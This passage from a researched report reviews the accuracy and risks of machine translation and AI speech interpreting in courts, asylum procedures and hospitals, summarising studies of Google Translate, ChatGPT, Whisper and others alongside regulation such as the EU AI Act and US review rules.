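The AI Act puts its heaviest obligations, including risk management, logging and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In the justice system, these are systems that help judges research facts and law, decide what they mean, or apply the law to a case. In migration, they include systems that help authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including the reliability of evidence.

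A translation tool does not fall into either group just because a court or asylum office uses it. The Act also exempts systems that only carry out a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. A tool that helps a clerk sort incoming mail fits this exemption. The exemption fits less well, and may not apply, in a case like that of the Afghan woman whose "I" became "we", where the translation itself supplied the evidence against her.

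The high-risk obligations for both areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Biel points to a more general duty in Article 4, which requires organisations that use AI to make sure their staff understand it well enough. Biel reads this as covering translators who use machine translation at work. Such training may make people more careful, but it does not require anyone to check a particular translation.

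### The case for use and the case for restriction

Courts turn to machine translation because they are short of interpreters. About 6.4 million Californians have limited English, according to the American Translators Association's *Judicial Council to Continue Efforts to Improve the Availability of Court Interpreters* (2025). The Judicial Council of California's *California Court Interpreter Workforce Study* (2025) found critical gaps in meeting their needs. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, according to Austin's *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (2026). As an example of the problem small courts face, the Council's 2020 working group cited Alpine County, which had two judges and no staff interpreter. The group hoped that an app would cost less than telephone interpreting.

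The advocates' letter gives examples of how the interpreter shortage harms people. In a Los Angeles eviction case, a judicial officer warned a Cantonese-speaking tenant's lawyer that insisting on an interpreter would hurt the tenant in settlement talks, because the landlord's legal fees would mount during the wait. Several courts tell people to bring a friend or relative to interpret. In Yuba County, staff gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining-order forms in English and told her to fill them in with Google Translate. Removing an official app does not prevent unofficial use like this, which leaves no log for anyone to examine.

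Still, a court that is short of interpreters may have alternatives to software. Many of the staff who answered the survey also used a telephone interpreting line, and some found it more accurate or faster than the app. The Council is also trying to increase the supply of interpreters. Its workforce pilot had 126 participants in 19 courts in early 2025, and pays for their training and exams in return for at least three years' work. Shortages make a stronger case for a program like Orange County's, where translators may get through more documents by correcting drafts, than for an app that courts use when nobody is available to check it.

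The first argument for restricting machine translation is due process, the right to a fair procedure. A mistranslated hearing date, for example, could lead to an arrest or a lost case, according to Spulak. Because of such risks, the advocates want a qualified human to approve every machine translation before it reaches a member of the public. Applied literally, that would rule out any live app, even for directions to the bathroom, so their position is stricter than Spulak's.

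Accountability is a separate objection. Many legal systems require certified human translations because, as Biel argues, a named professional then takes responsibility for the result. A court can question an interpreter about a word, or remove one who keeps leaving things out, but it cannot do either with an app. A disclaimer shifts the risk to the reader, who is least able to find the error.

Confidentiality is the easiest concern to address. Spulak warns that providers of free tools may use what people type to train their systems. Biel recalls that in 2017 the Norwegian oil company Statoil used a free online translator and left contracts, dismissal letters and passwords searchable on Google. The Council's working group avoided free products for this reason and recommended a system in which the courts control the data, which protects privacy but does not improve accuracy.

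Those who argue for restriction also have a professional interest in human translation. Biel trains translators, and the American Translators Association, whose warnings Spulak quotes, represents them. But their central point, that someone must compare the two texts, does not depend on who makes it, and there is evidence that lawyers often skip this comparison. Biel cites surveys from Greece and Canada in which legal professionals regularly used free machine translation and were satisfied with it, while a substantial share corrected little or nothing.

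## Written discharge instructions in hospitals

American hospitals must already have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of an important text, a rule like the one the advocates want for California's courts. In practice, many patients get no translation, and some get one that a doctor copied from a free website.

Most of the research concerns discharge instructions, the written advice a patient takes home from a hospital. They explain the diagnosis and medicines, list follow-up appointments, and describe the symptoms for which the patient should return. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly run real instructions through machine translation and had people assess the results. Nobody appears to have done the same for asylum statements or court evidence.

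### Google Translate in 2019

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, used 100 sets of instructions that clinicians had typed for emergency patients, deliberately including many with medication changes. Google Translate, which had switched to NMT a couple of years earlier, translated them into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English, and two clinicians rated each sentence for accuracy and the potential harm of any error. A third clinician settled disagreements.

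The instructions contained 647 sentences. Google Translate got 594 right in Spanish (92%) and 522 in Chinese (81%). The clinicians thought 15 of the Spanish sentences and 50 of the Chinese ones could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm. Later accounts quote these figures as 2% and 8%, which are shares of all 647 sentences.

Two later accounts use a different denominator for these percentages. *Google Translate in ER for Spanish, Chinese discharge orders better than nothing*, in Becker's Hospital Review, presents them as shares of the inaccurate translations, which would mean one harmful sentence in Spanish and ten in Chinese. In fact, potentially harmful sentences made up 28% of the inaccurate ones in Spanish and 40% in Chinese. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) treats the percentages as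 shares of whole sets of discharge instructions. A set had six or seven sentences on average, so the share of sets with at least one potentially harmful sentence was almost certainly higher. The formula given earlier for asylum statements would put it at about 14% in Spanish and 41% in Chinese if the errors were independent, and lower if they clustered in the same sets.

One discharge instruction told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. Clinicians use "hold" to mean "stop taking", but the Spanish translation told the patient to keep the medicine, and the Chinese translation told them to keep taking it. Clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening.

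Khoong and colleagues did not count omissions separately, but at least two of their published examples contain one. In a list of drugs, the Chinese version gave the dose and timing of Valium ("every 8 hours take 5 mg muscle spasm") but omitted the drug's name. In another example, the English version listed worsening abdominal pain among the symptoms for which the patient should come back, and the Chinese version left out the pain. The clinicians rated both sentences as clinically significant.

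The method may have missed some errors. A second translator rechecked every back-translation that the clinicians had marked as inaccurate, in case the back-translator had caused the error. Nobody rechecked the ones marked as accurate, so if a back-translator had unconsciously fixed a badly translated sentence, the translation would have counted as accurate.

### Other languages and newer systems

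Taira and colleagues tested 20 phrases that their emergency department in Los Angeles County often used. Google Translate translated them into seven languages, and 20 native speakers, none of whom worked in health care or interpreting, explained in English what each translation in their language meant. They gave 400 ratings of the 140 translations, and in 330 of these (82.5%) the translation kept the phrase's meaning. Spanish scored highest at 94%, followed by Tagalog (90%), Korean (82.5%), Chinese (81.7%), Vietnamese (77.5%), Farsi (67.5%) and Armenian (55%). Only two people rated the Armenian translations, and the 95% confidence interval for the Armenian score runs from 38% to 71%.

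Machine translation into Armenian turned advice to take over-the-counter ibuprofen into advice to take an anti-tank missile, which a patient would at least recognize as a mistake. An error in Chinese was more dangerous. The English told patients that their level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that they should stop taking it until a doctor had reviewed the results. The Chinese version replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean", so a patient who followed it would have stopped eating soybeans and kept taking the drug.

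A doctor or nurse practitioner on the research team also scored the severity of errors from 1 to 5, where 5 was best. The averages ranged from 3.4 for Armenian to 4.8 for Spanish, but the study gives no rate of harmful errors. Most later studies use similar scales for fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity. Adequacy, the amount of information the translation keeps, comes closest to measuring omission, but raters score it for a whole passage rather than counting what is missing.

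ChatGPT entered the comparison with Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*. They had ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and professional translators put 20 standardised instructions for children's conditions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. In Spanish and Portuguese, both programs scored about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's ratings and 23.3% of Google Translate's indicated an error that could be clinically significant, compared with 8.3% for the professionals. (These must be shares of ratings, because 8.3% of 20 instructions is not a whole number.)

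*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind the 2019 study, tested GPT-4 and Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. The test used 50 sets of emergency instructions, according to Farrell's *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities* (2025). Professional translators again put the output back into English, and clinicians looked for errors and potential harm. Both tools translated at least 90% of the Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately and did less well in Russian. The potential for harm was 6% or less. GPT-4 was generally more accurate. An early conference abstract, Khoong's *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, gives Chinese scores of 94.6% for GPT and 89.5% for Google Translate, which had scored 81% in 2019 on different instructions. In Russian, Google Translate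 turned "hold the kidney medicine" into "continue the medicine", while GPT-4 translated it correctly.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. This is a small study, with four instructions of 65 to 109 words and one hospital translator per language to judge them. Across all the languages, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference between tools was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The paper reports five potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4. (Its breakdown by language lists two Albanian instructions and one Portuguese instruction with potential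 harm for each of those two tools, which makes six.)

The translators commented on one clear omission. The Albanian instructions for a pregnant woman with vaginal bleeding left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", so she might have thought the baby's result was her own. ChatGPT-4 also added an explanation of an acronym for the patient's condition. This is hard to call an error, because Albanian does not use acronyms for medical conditions and a patient would not have recognised one left in English.

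The best result so far is for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate 100 randomly chosen emergency instructions that clinicians had written as free text. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two medical interpreters gave the translations an average of 5.0 out of 5 for both completeness and severity. One reviewer marked down a translation for rendering "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, a standard Spanish term that the team accepted. Finding no harmful errors in 100 instructions is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three.

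Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the tool versions in the Albanian study date from 2024, so even the papers published in 2026 describe systems that their developers have since replaced several times. Newer models probably do better, but a good score in Spanish poorly predicts how they handle languages with much less training text.

### How professional translators scored

The best alternative a patient has to a machine translation is a human one, and human translators also make mistakes. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of the two in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They divided 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, an NMT system, each translated the sections into four languages. Other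 professional translators then scored both versions without being told which was which, though they may sometimes have guessed.

The table shows how often they found a clinically impactful error, meaning one that could harm the patient, impair care or delay it.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
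| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The professional Chinese translations had at least one such error in 20 of the 34 instructions. That is surprisingly high for the method every other study treats as the standard, and it suggests both that the judges were strict and that the translators made mistakes. Machine translation was much worse than professional translation in three of the four languages. In Spanish, the two did equally well when errors were counted by section, but the machine translations had errors in eight of the 34 instructions and the professional ones in four. Martos and colleagues report no significant difference in Spanish, but a study of only 34 instructions could easily miss a real one.

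Two of the published scoring examples are omissions, at opposite ends of the scale. One translation dropped a sentence telling a patient who felt unwell to take rescue and controller medicines, and received the worst possible score. The other dropped "on-call" from a line about phoning the orthopaedic resident, and the judges thought this would make no difference to care.

The hospital had considered an LLM but chose an NMT system, partly because its informatics staff feared that an LLM would hallucinate. Its language staff also preferred the NMT output, but their trial covered only two instructions per language, too few to settle which system was better. Kong and colleagues and Wu, Mackey and colleagues found GPT-4 at least as good as Google Translate, but ChatGPT made more potentially significant errors in Haitian Creole. The hospital's NMT system still made a clinically impactful error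 in 92% of the sections it translated into Somali.

Professional translators can also omit information. Elliott, Guitard and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information*, review 19 studies, including a 2016 test on six sentences from a diabetes handout. The human translator's Spanish version of one sentence kept only about half of the information, while Google Translate's Spanish versions each kept more than three quarters.

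### Why the results disagree

Findings for Vietnamese vary widely. The translator in the study by Wu, Mackey and colleagues found nothing potentially harmful in the Vietnamese output of any of the three tools. Martos and colleagues' judges found clinically impactful errors in 41% of sections. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), which tested ChatGPT-3.5 on two urology handouts, called its error rate in Vietnamese unacceptably high. The tests used different systems, but they also differed in nearly every other way.

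The error rate depends heavily on the unit counted. In Azure's Chinese translations, the same judges found errors in 52% of sections and 88% of whole instructions. The 2019 Chinese results were counted by sentence, a smaller unit than a section, and 7.7% of sentences were potentially harmful. At that rate, about 15% to 33% of passages with two to five sentences would contain at least one such sentence. The different units could therefore explain much of the gap between 8% in 2019 and 52% in 2025, but probably not all of it.

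Raters also use different thresholds for harm. Khoong and colleagues counted errors that were clinically significant or life-threatening. Martos and colleagues included anything that might delay care, and the translators who worked with Wu, Mackey and colleagues could rate an unexplained acronym as harmful.

Some judges are also better placed to spot errors. Martos and colleagues point out that earlier studies relied on volunteer native speakers or bilingual physicians, and expect professional translators to be more discerning. Taira and colleagues thought that their volunteers had matched the professional translators of the 2019 study almost exactly, with 6% of ratings inaccurate in Spanish and 18% in Chinese, against 8% and 19%. But the two groups judged different texts, and in 2019 clinicians had scored the accuracy while the translators supplied the back-translations. The similar percentages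 therefore don't show that patients and professionals would judge a translation alike. (How well physicians judge translations is a separate question, taken up later.)

The quality of the English text also affects the translation. Standardised instructions have usually been edited, whereas doctors type free text in a hurry at the end of a visit. In 2019, one clinician wrote that a patient had a "low back stain" instead of a strain. Google Translate translated the typo literally, as a patch in Spanish and a spot in Chinese. Someone reading the English would have understood what the doctor meant. Among sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, 20% were translated inaccurately into Spanish and 41% into Chinese. After adjusting for other features of the sentence, Khoong and colleagues found that such mistakes multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by 2.6 in both languages.

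In Chinese translations, medical terms and colloquial phrases in the English raised the odds of a potentially harmful error, although only ten sentences were colloquial. In Spanish, the risk was higher in instructions written above an eighth-grade reading level and in sentences about follow-up care. Abbreviations had no clear statistical effect in 2019, but "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. In the Albanian and Portuguese tests, Google Translate left "PCP", for primary care physician, in English, so a patient told to call theirs might not have known whom to call.

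Translators in that study also criticised the tools for translating medicine names. They wanted the English names kept so that patients could identify the drugs at an American pharmacy. Leaving a word in English can therefore be an error or the safest choice, depending on the word, and a general accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

None of these studies of discharge instructions reports what share of errors were omissions or additions. The closest count in health text comes from a 2021 study of Google Translate's Arabic versions of COVID-19 information. Elliott and colleagues' summary of that study lists 20 word-level errors, with more omissions than additions. This agrees with *HalOmi*, where omissions also seemed more common than hallucinations, but the count is small and comes from polished public information.

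### The federal review requirement

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. One of its implementing regulations, 45 CFR 92.201, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The regulations also expect a qualified translator to work without changes, omissions or additions.

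Discharge instructions nearly always meet at least one of these conditions, and "Hold the kidney medicine" arguably meets all three. The duty does not cover every text a hospital translates, though short summaries of the rule sometimes suggest that it does. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues think that fully automatic translation may be permissible for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, in languages where a system has proved reliable.

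The Department of Health and Human Services adopted the requirement for human review in 2024. The 2025 executive order that revoked the older language-access order did not repeal it, because repeal would require a new rule from the department. In a paper published in April 2026, Wu, Mackey and colleagues still describe human review as mandatory.

A hospital that can't find a translator in time can comply with the review rule by not giving the patient a machine translation, but the patient may then go home with instructions in English. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a recent finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Farrell reports that the share at UCSF Health in San Francisco rose from 3% in autumn 2023 to 21% by the following summer, after a project led by medical students. Farrell describes the review rule and uncertainty about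 liability as barriers to wider use of machine translation. Makers of electronic record systems are unlikely to build in automatic translation until someone settles who is responsible for a bad translation.

Carreras Tartak and colleagues write that clinicians who attempt a translation on their own often use tools such as Google Translate, which hospitals generally have not approved and cannot audit. The rule applies to these translations too, but a hospital can hardly review one it doesn't know about.

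### What human review gained and cost

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested the arrangement the rule calls for. They took 20 free-text instructions from a children's hospital, averaging about 75 words, and had ChatGPT-4o translate them into six languages. A professional linguist then post-edited each translation, and a different linguist translated the English from scratch. Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers judged all three versions without knowing how each was produced.

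| Language | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch | Overall quality of the post-edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar to professional |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Higher |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Higher |

Post-editing helped most where ChatGPT-4o's translations were weakest. In Armenian, it raised the average score for overall quality from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the professional translation. Across the six languages, judges preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Unedited ChatGPT came last in every language except Spanish. In Bengali, it scored about as well as the professional translation (3.6 against 3.5), although Bengali is usually classed as poorly represented in digital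 text.

Post-editing took 7.1 minutes on average and translation from scratch took 16.8. The saving was smallest in Armenian, at less than two minutes, because the linguist had so much to correct. Different people did the two jobs, so some of the difference may reflect how fast each person works.

The Somali result is the most worrying. ChatGPT's Somali was among its poorest output, yet the post-editor spent under four minutes on each text. The edited version scored lower than the professional translation on adequacy, the measure that would reflect missing information, although its scores for meaning and overall quality were similar. The post-editor may have trusted a fluent draft too much. Brewster, Tse and colleagues mention over-reliance on automated output as a general risk of human review, but they did not test for it here. Only two linguists per language rated adequacy, so one lenient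 or severe rater could have shifted the result.

The study measured the linguists' working time but not the price of either method, and it excluded administration and queueing time. Those delays may matter more to a patient waiting to go home. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional translation might take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly takes several days. Saving ten minutes of a linguist's work helps only if a linguist is available to start. Hospitals could also use the time saved to translate more instructions, which might be the larger benefit because so few patients receive translated ones.

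### Potential harm and actual harm

Every harm figure given here is an estimate by clinicians or translators, who read a sentence and judged what a patient might do with it. None of the studies checked whether patients took the wrong dose or missed an appointment after going home, and none documents an injury caused by a machine-translated discharge instruction. Of the 19 studies of health information that Elliott and colleagues reviewed, one involved members of the public and none involved patients.

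The ratings could overestimate real harm, because many patients also hear their instructions through an interpreter, read the medicine label or phone the hospital when something makes no sense, and any of these could stop an error from causing harm. They could also be too low. The volunteers in Los Angeles had lived in the United States for more than 20 years on average and could read English, while a recent immigrant who has never used an American hospital might not guess that a strange sentence was meant to say something else.

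The lack of a documented injury is weak evidence that machine translation is safe. If a mistranslation led a patient to keep taking a kidney medicine, the hospital's record would contain the correct English instruction, and staff might conclude that the patient had ignored it. Only a copy of the translation would show otherwise, and a doctor who used a free website may not have kept one.

Leaving instructions in English also has risks. Medical Xpress (2019) recounts Khoong's story of a patient with a neck injury who left an emergency department with a cervical collar but did not understand that they had to wear it. The patient came back with the collar and the English instructions and asked what the instructions said. Khoong thought patients would be better off with a Google Translate translation than with no written translation.

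The early studies differ mainly on that judgement. Khoong and colleagues accepted Google Translate as a supplement if the patient also received the English text, a warning about possible errors and a spoken explanation. A relative who reads English could then compare the two versions. Taira and colleagues had accuracy figures for Spanish and Chinese close to those of Khoong and colleagues, but they also tested Farsi and Armenian, and after seeing those results they concluded that hospitals should not rely on the tool. They recommended giving the patient the English sheet, having a certified interpreter go through it aloud, and asking the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words before the interpreter leaves the line.

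## Spoken machine interpreting in hospitals and public services

Taira and colleagues wanted an interpreter on the line to go through the discharge sheet with the patient. Often no interpreter is available, so staff speak into a phone app, which speaks the translation aloud a few seconds later. Compared with written translation, this adds two conversions, from sound to text and from text back to sound, and either can lose or add content. But in a conversation, a confused listener can at least ask again.

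### From one voice to another

Most apps work in stages. The phone records the speaker, and speech recognition software transcribes the recording. An NMT system or an LLM translates the transcript, and a synthetic voice reads out the translation. LingualAI, an app that researchers at UTHealth Houston built for clinics, also refines the transcript before translation, using the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, report that the whole sequence takes 9.7 seconds per message on average.

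Suppose a doctor asks about chest pain. The patient answers in Spanish, "No me duele ahora" ("It doesn't hurt now"), pauses, and adds "pero anoche sí" ("but it did last night"). The table shows what the doctor would hear if one stage failed and the others worked perfectly.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What the doctor hears |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The app stops recording at the pause | It doesn't hurt now. |
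| Speech recognition | The software inserts words during the pause | It doesn't hurt now, I took the tablets, but it did last night. |
| Translation | The system omits "anoche" | It doesn't hurt now, but it did. |
| Synthetic voice | The connection drops | It doesn't hurt now, but it… |

The doctor would notice the last failure, but the other three leave a sensible English sentence. In the first row, the transcript reads "No me duele ahora", which is also a complete sentence in Spanish. Even a flawless translation would omit last night's pain, because the translation system receives only the transcript.

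Information theory states this limit as the data processing inequality. Let *X* be what the patient said, *Y* the transcript, and *Z* a translation that software makes from the transcript alone. Then

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

where I(*X*; *Y*) measures how much the transcript reveals about the patient's words. The translation can't reveal more about them than the transcript does. A system that also uses the earlier conversation can do somewhat better, for instance by correcting a misheard drug name that the doctor has just mentioned. But if nobody has mentioned last night, the software could only guess at the missing pain, and the guess would be an addition even if it happened to be true.

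*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested AI scribes, which write the medical note from a recording of the visit, in simulated English–Spanish consultations. The scribes copied interpreters' errors into the notes.

A direct speech-to-speech system uses one neural network to turn speech in one language into speech in another. It does not have to translate from a finished transcript, so a misheard word is less likely to distort the rest of the translation, and some of the speaker's tone can carry over. It still builds its output step by step from probabilities, so it can omit and add content as text systems do. Some direct systems produce text along the way, but if the app displays none, the speaker cannot check whether the system recognised their words correctly.

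### Text from silence

The invented tablets in the table resemble errors made by Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe 13,140 short English recordings twice each in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers looked for transcripts that differed between the two runs and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

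Whisper invented text for 187 recordings (1.4%) in at least one of the two runs. In total, 312 of about 26,300 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text, hence the "roughly 1%" in the study's summary. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was identical in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. These contained violence or sexual content; made-up names, relationships or illnesses; or what the study calls false authority, such as a web address. An invented illness could mislead a doctor, but "Thank you for watching!", which the study counts as false authority, is unlikely to.

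Pauses made invented text somewhat more likely. Silence made up an average of 29% of the recordings that produced invented text, compared with 26% of the rest. After adjustment for word count and the speaker's background, an extra ten percentage points of silence raised the odds of invented text by about 10%. Speakers with aphasia, who pause more, had invented text in 1.7% of their recordings, compared with 1.2% for the control group. A patient who hesitates before describing an assault might run the same risk, but the study did not test such interviews.

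These figures are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper invented text for at least 56 of 6,185 recordings (0.9%), 53 of them from speakers with aphasia, but its transcripts date from October 2023, before the update. Five rival services produced no invented text in the same test. The paper also quotes a case from the earlier study, in which a speaker mentioned a viral illness and Whisper added that they had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

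Later researchers have mostly tested recordings that contain no speech, where any text is an invention. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on various noises and natural sounds. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the same version produced text for 86.9% of a different set of sounds, and they cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals.

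Speech recognition models other than Whisper also produce text when no one is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, four of them did so for 25% to 36% of noise-only files. The researchers' own model did so for 4.5%.

Percentages like these are not comparable with Koenecke and colleagues' 1.4%, because nearly all the recordings in that study contained speech. Audio without speech will be rare in an app that records only while someone holds down a button, but common in one that records continuously in a busy ward, unless the app filters out silence and noise first.

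### How often human interpreters make errors

Human interpreters also leave things out. In a 2012 study, researchers recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 interpreting errors, or about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have clinical consequences.

| Who interpreted | Visits | Share of errors with potential consequences |
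|---|---|---|
| A professional | 20 | 12% |
| An untrained person, such as a relative | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

Training made more difference than experience. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of those errors had potential consequences. Those with less training made a median of 33, and 12% of those errors had potential consequences. Very roughly, that is one potentially consequential error every four visits for the group with more training and four per visit for the group with less.

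An earlier study of 13 pediatric visits, from 2003, found a similar 31 errors per visit, of which 52% were omissions and 8% additions. In that study, 63% of errors were classed as potentially consequential, compared with 18% in the later one, so the threshold for harm evidently differed. In a third study, untrained interpreters were inaccurate in 54% of speech segments, and professionals, whether in person or by video, in about a quarter. The untrained interpreters omitted more and answered for the patient or clinician more often.

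A fair evaluation therefore compares an app with whoever would otherwise interpret. A relative may omit more than a good app, and a well-trained interpreter probably omits less.

### Independent tests of the apps

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with trained interpreters. The researchers took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded clinic visits, averaging 78.5 words, with the hesitations left in. In early 2026, a researcher read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode, while one interpreter per language worked from the original recordings. Professional translators translated all the results back into English. A clinician who did not know which results came from the app then judged whether the errors mattered medically.

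| Language | Passages with clinical errors, app | Passages with clinical errors, interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one passage, the translation changed the instruction "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "If you don't have a headache every morning". In another, the doctor wanted to check for autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, but the translation omitted the disease and mentioned "self-prevention" instead.

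The gap is large, but the study's design makes its exact size uncertain. One researcher marked the app's passages for errors and another marked the interpreters', so if one was stricter, that could have affected which passages the clinician saw. The clinician was supposed to review only passages already marked as wrong, yet the published table lists more clinical errors than language errors for the app in Burmese and Swahili. The researcher's reading was probably easier for the app to recognise than speech in a real consultation, but a passage of nearly 80 words is a lot to give an app at once. The interpreters had completed four-week courses, and none held national certification. The Amharic interpreter made language errors in nine passages, three more than the app.

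Feinberg and colleagues tested only doctors' speech, with no patient to answer or ask for a repeat. Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues staged both sides of the conversation in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (2025). In early 2023, a professional interpreter played the parent of a feverish child and a bilingual clinician played an English-speaking doctor. They used Google Translate's conversation mode, which displays a transcript of what each person says. A speaker who saw a mistake in their own transcript could repeat the passage up to twice. Each language had 109 passages.

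| Language | Misinterpreted at first | Noticed and corrected | Noticed but not corrected | Not noticed | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 93.6% |
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 95.4% |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 83.5% |
| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 94.5% |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 87.2% |

Reading the transcript caught most errors in Spanish but few in Mandarin. This check can reveal speech recognition errors, as when the app transcribed "little one" as "Italy won" before translating into French, but not errors in translating a correct transcript. When an Urdu speaker said that the child would normally have had two or three extra nappies, the app transcribed the sentence correctly but translated the number for the doctor as "between one and 2000". The California clerks who read English transcripts at the counter could not catch this kind of error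 either.

Across the five languages, the app omitted words in 5 of the 545 passages, added words in 15 and registered wrong words in 69. The low number of omissions is encouraging, but the speakers used standard pronunciation and the passages were usually short. The app performed worse with dialect in every language.

The app was also more accurate out of English than into it, so the doctor was more likely than the parent to receive a wrong message. In written text, by contrast, the M2M-100 models usually hallucinated more when translating out of English. Weaker speech recognition in the other languages may explain the difference.

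A third test used transcripts of real consultations. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, recorded 20 heart and lung appointments in Taiwan. They typed the transcripts into ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google Translate, so neither tool had to recognise speech. Eight medical interpreters scored the translations of 40 exchanges from 0 to 5 for accuracy. ChatGPT's median was 5 and Google Translate's was 2. The researchers had chosen the 40 from exchanges on which the tools disagreed, so the scores do not represent the whole consultations.

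One published example shows a risk in ChatGPT's fluency. A relative stumbled over a word while saying that the patient's kidney readings were very bad and that he really could not have any more injections. Google Translate produced nonsense about the patient's finger and "kidney index finger". ChatGPT's Japanese was clear, and the study presents it as correct, but it added that someone had told the relative injections were out of the question. A doctor might reasonably look for whoever gave that advice. The interpreters who scored the translations liked how ChatGPT tidied up broken sentences and spelled out what the speaker had implied. This makes a conversation easier to follow, but it can also add content.

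### A developer's own test

Singh and colleagues' results for LingualAI come from the institution that built it. Pairs of English and Spanish speakers acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations, with 33 lines in all. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and two certified interpreters on a scale of 1 to 5. On completeness, the measure closest to omission, the interpreters averaged 4.87 and the app 4.73. The gap was within the 0.30 points the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The app also met that standard for meaning and terminology but not for clarity, where it trailed by half a point.

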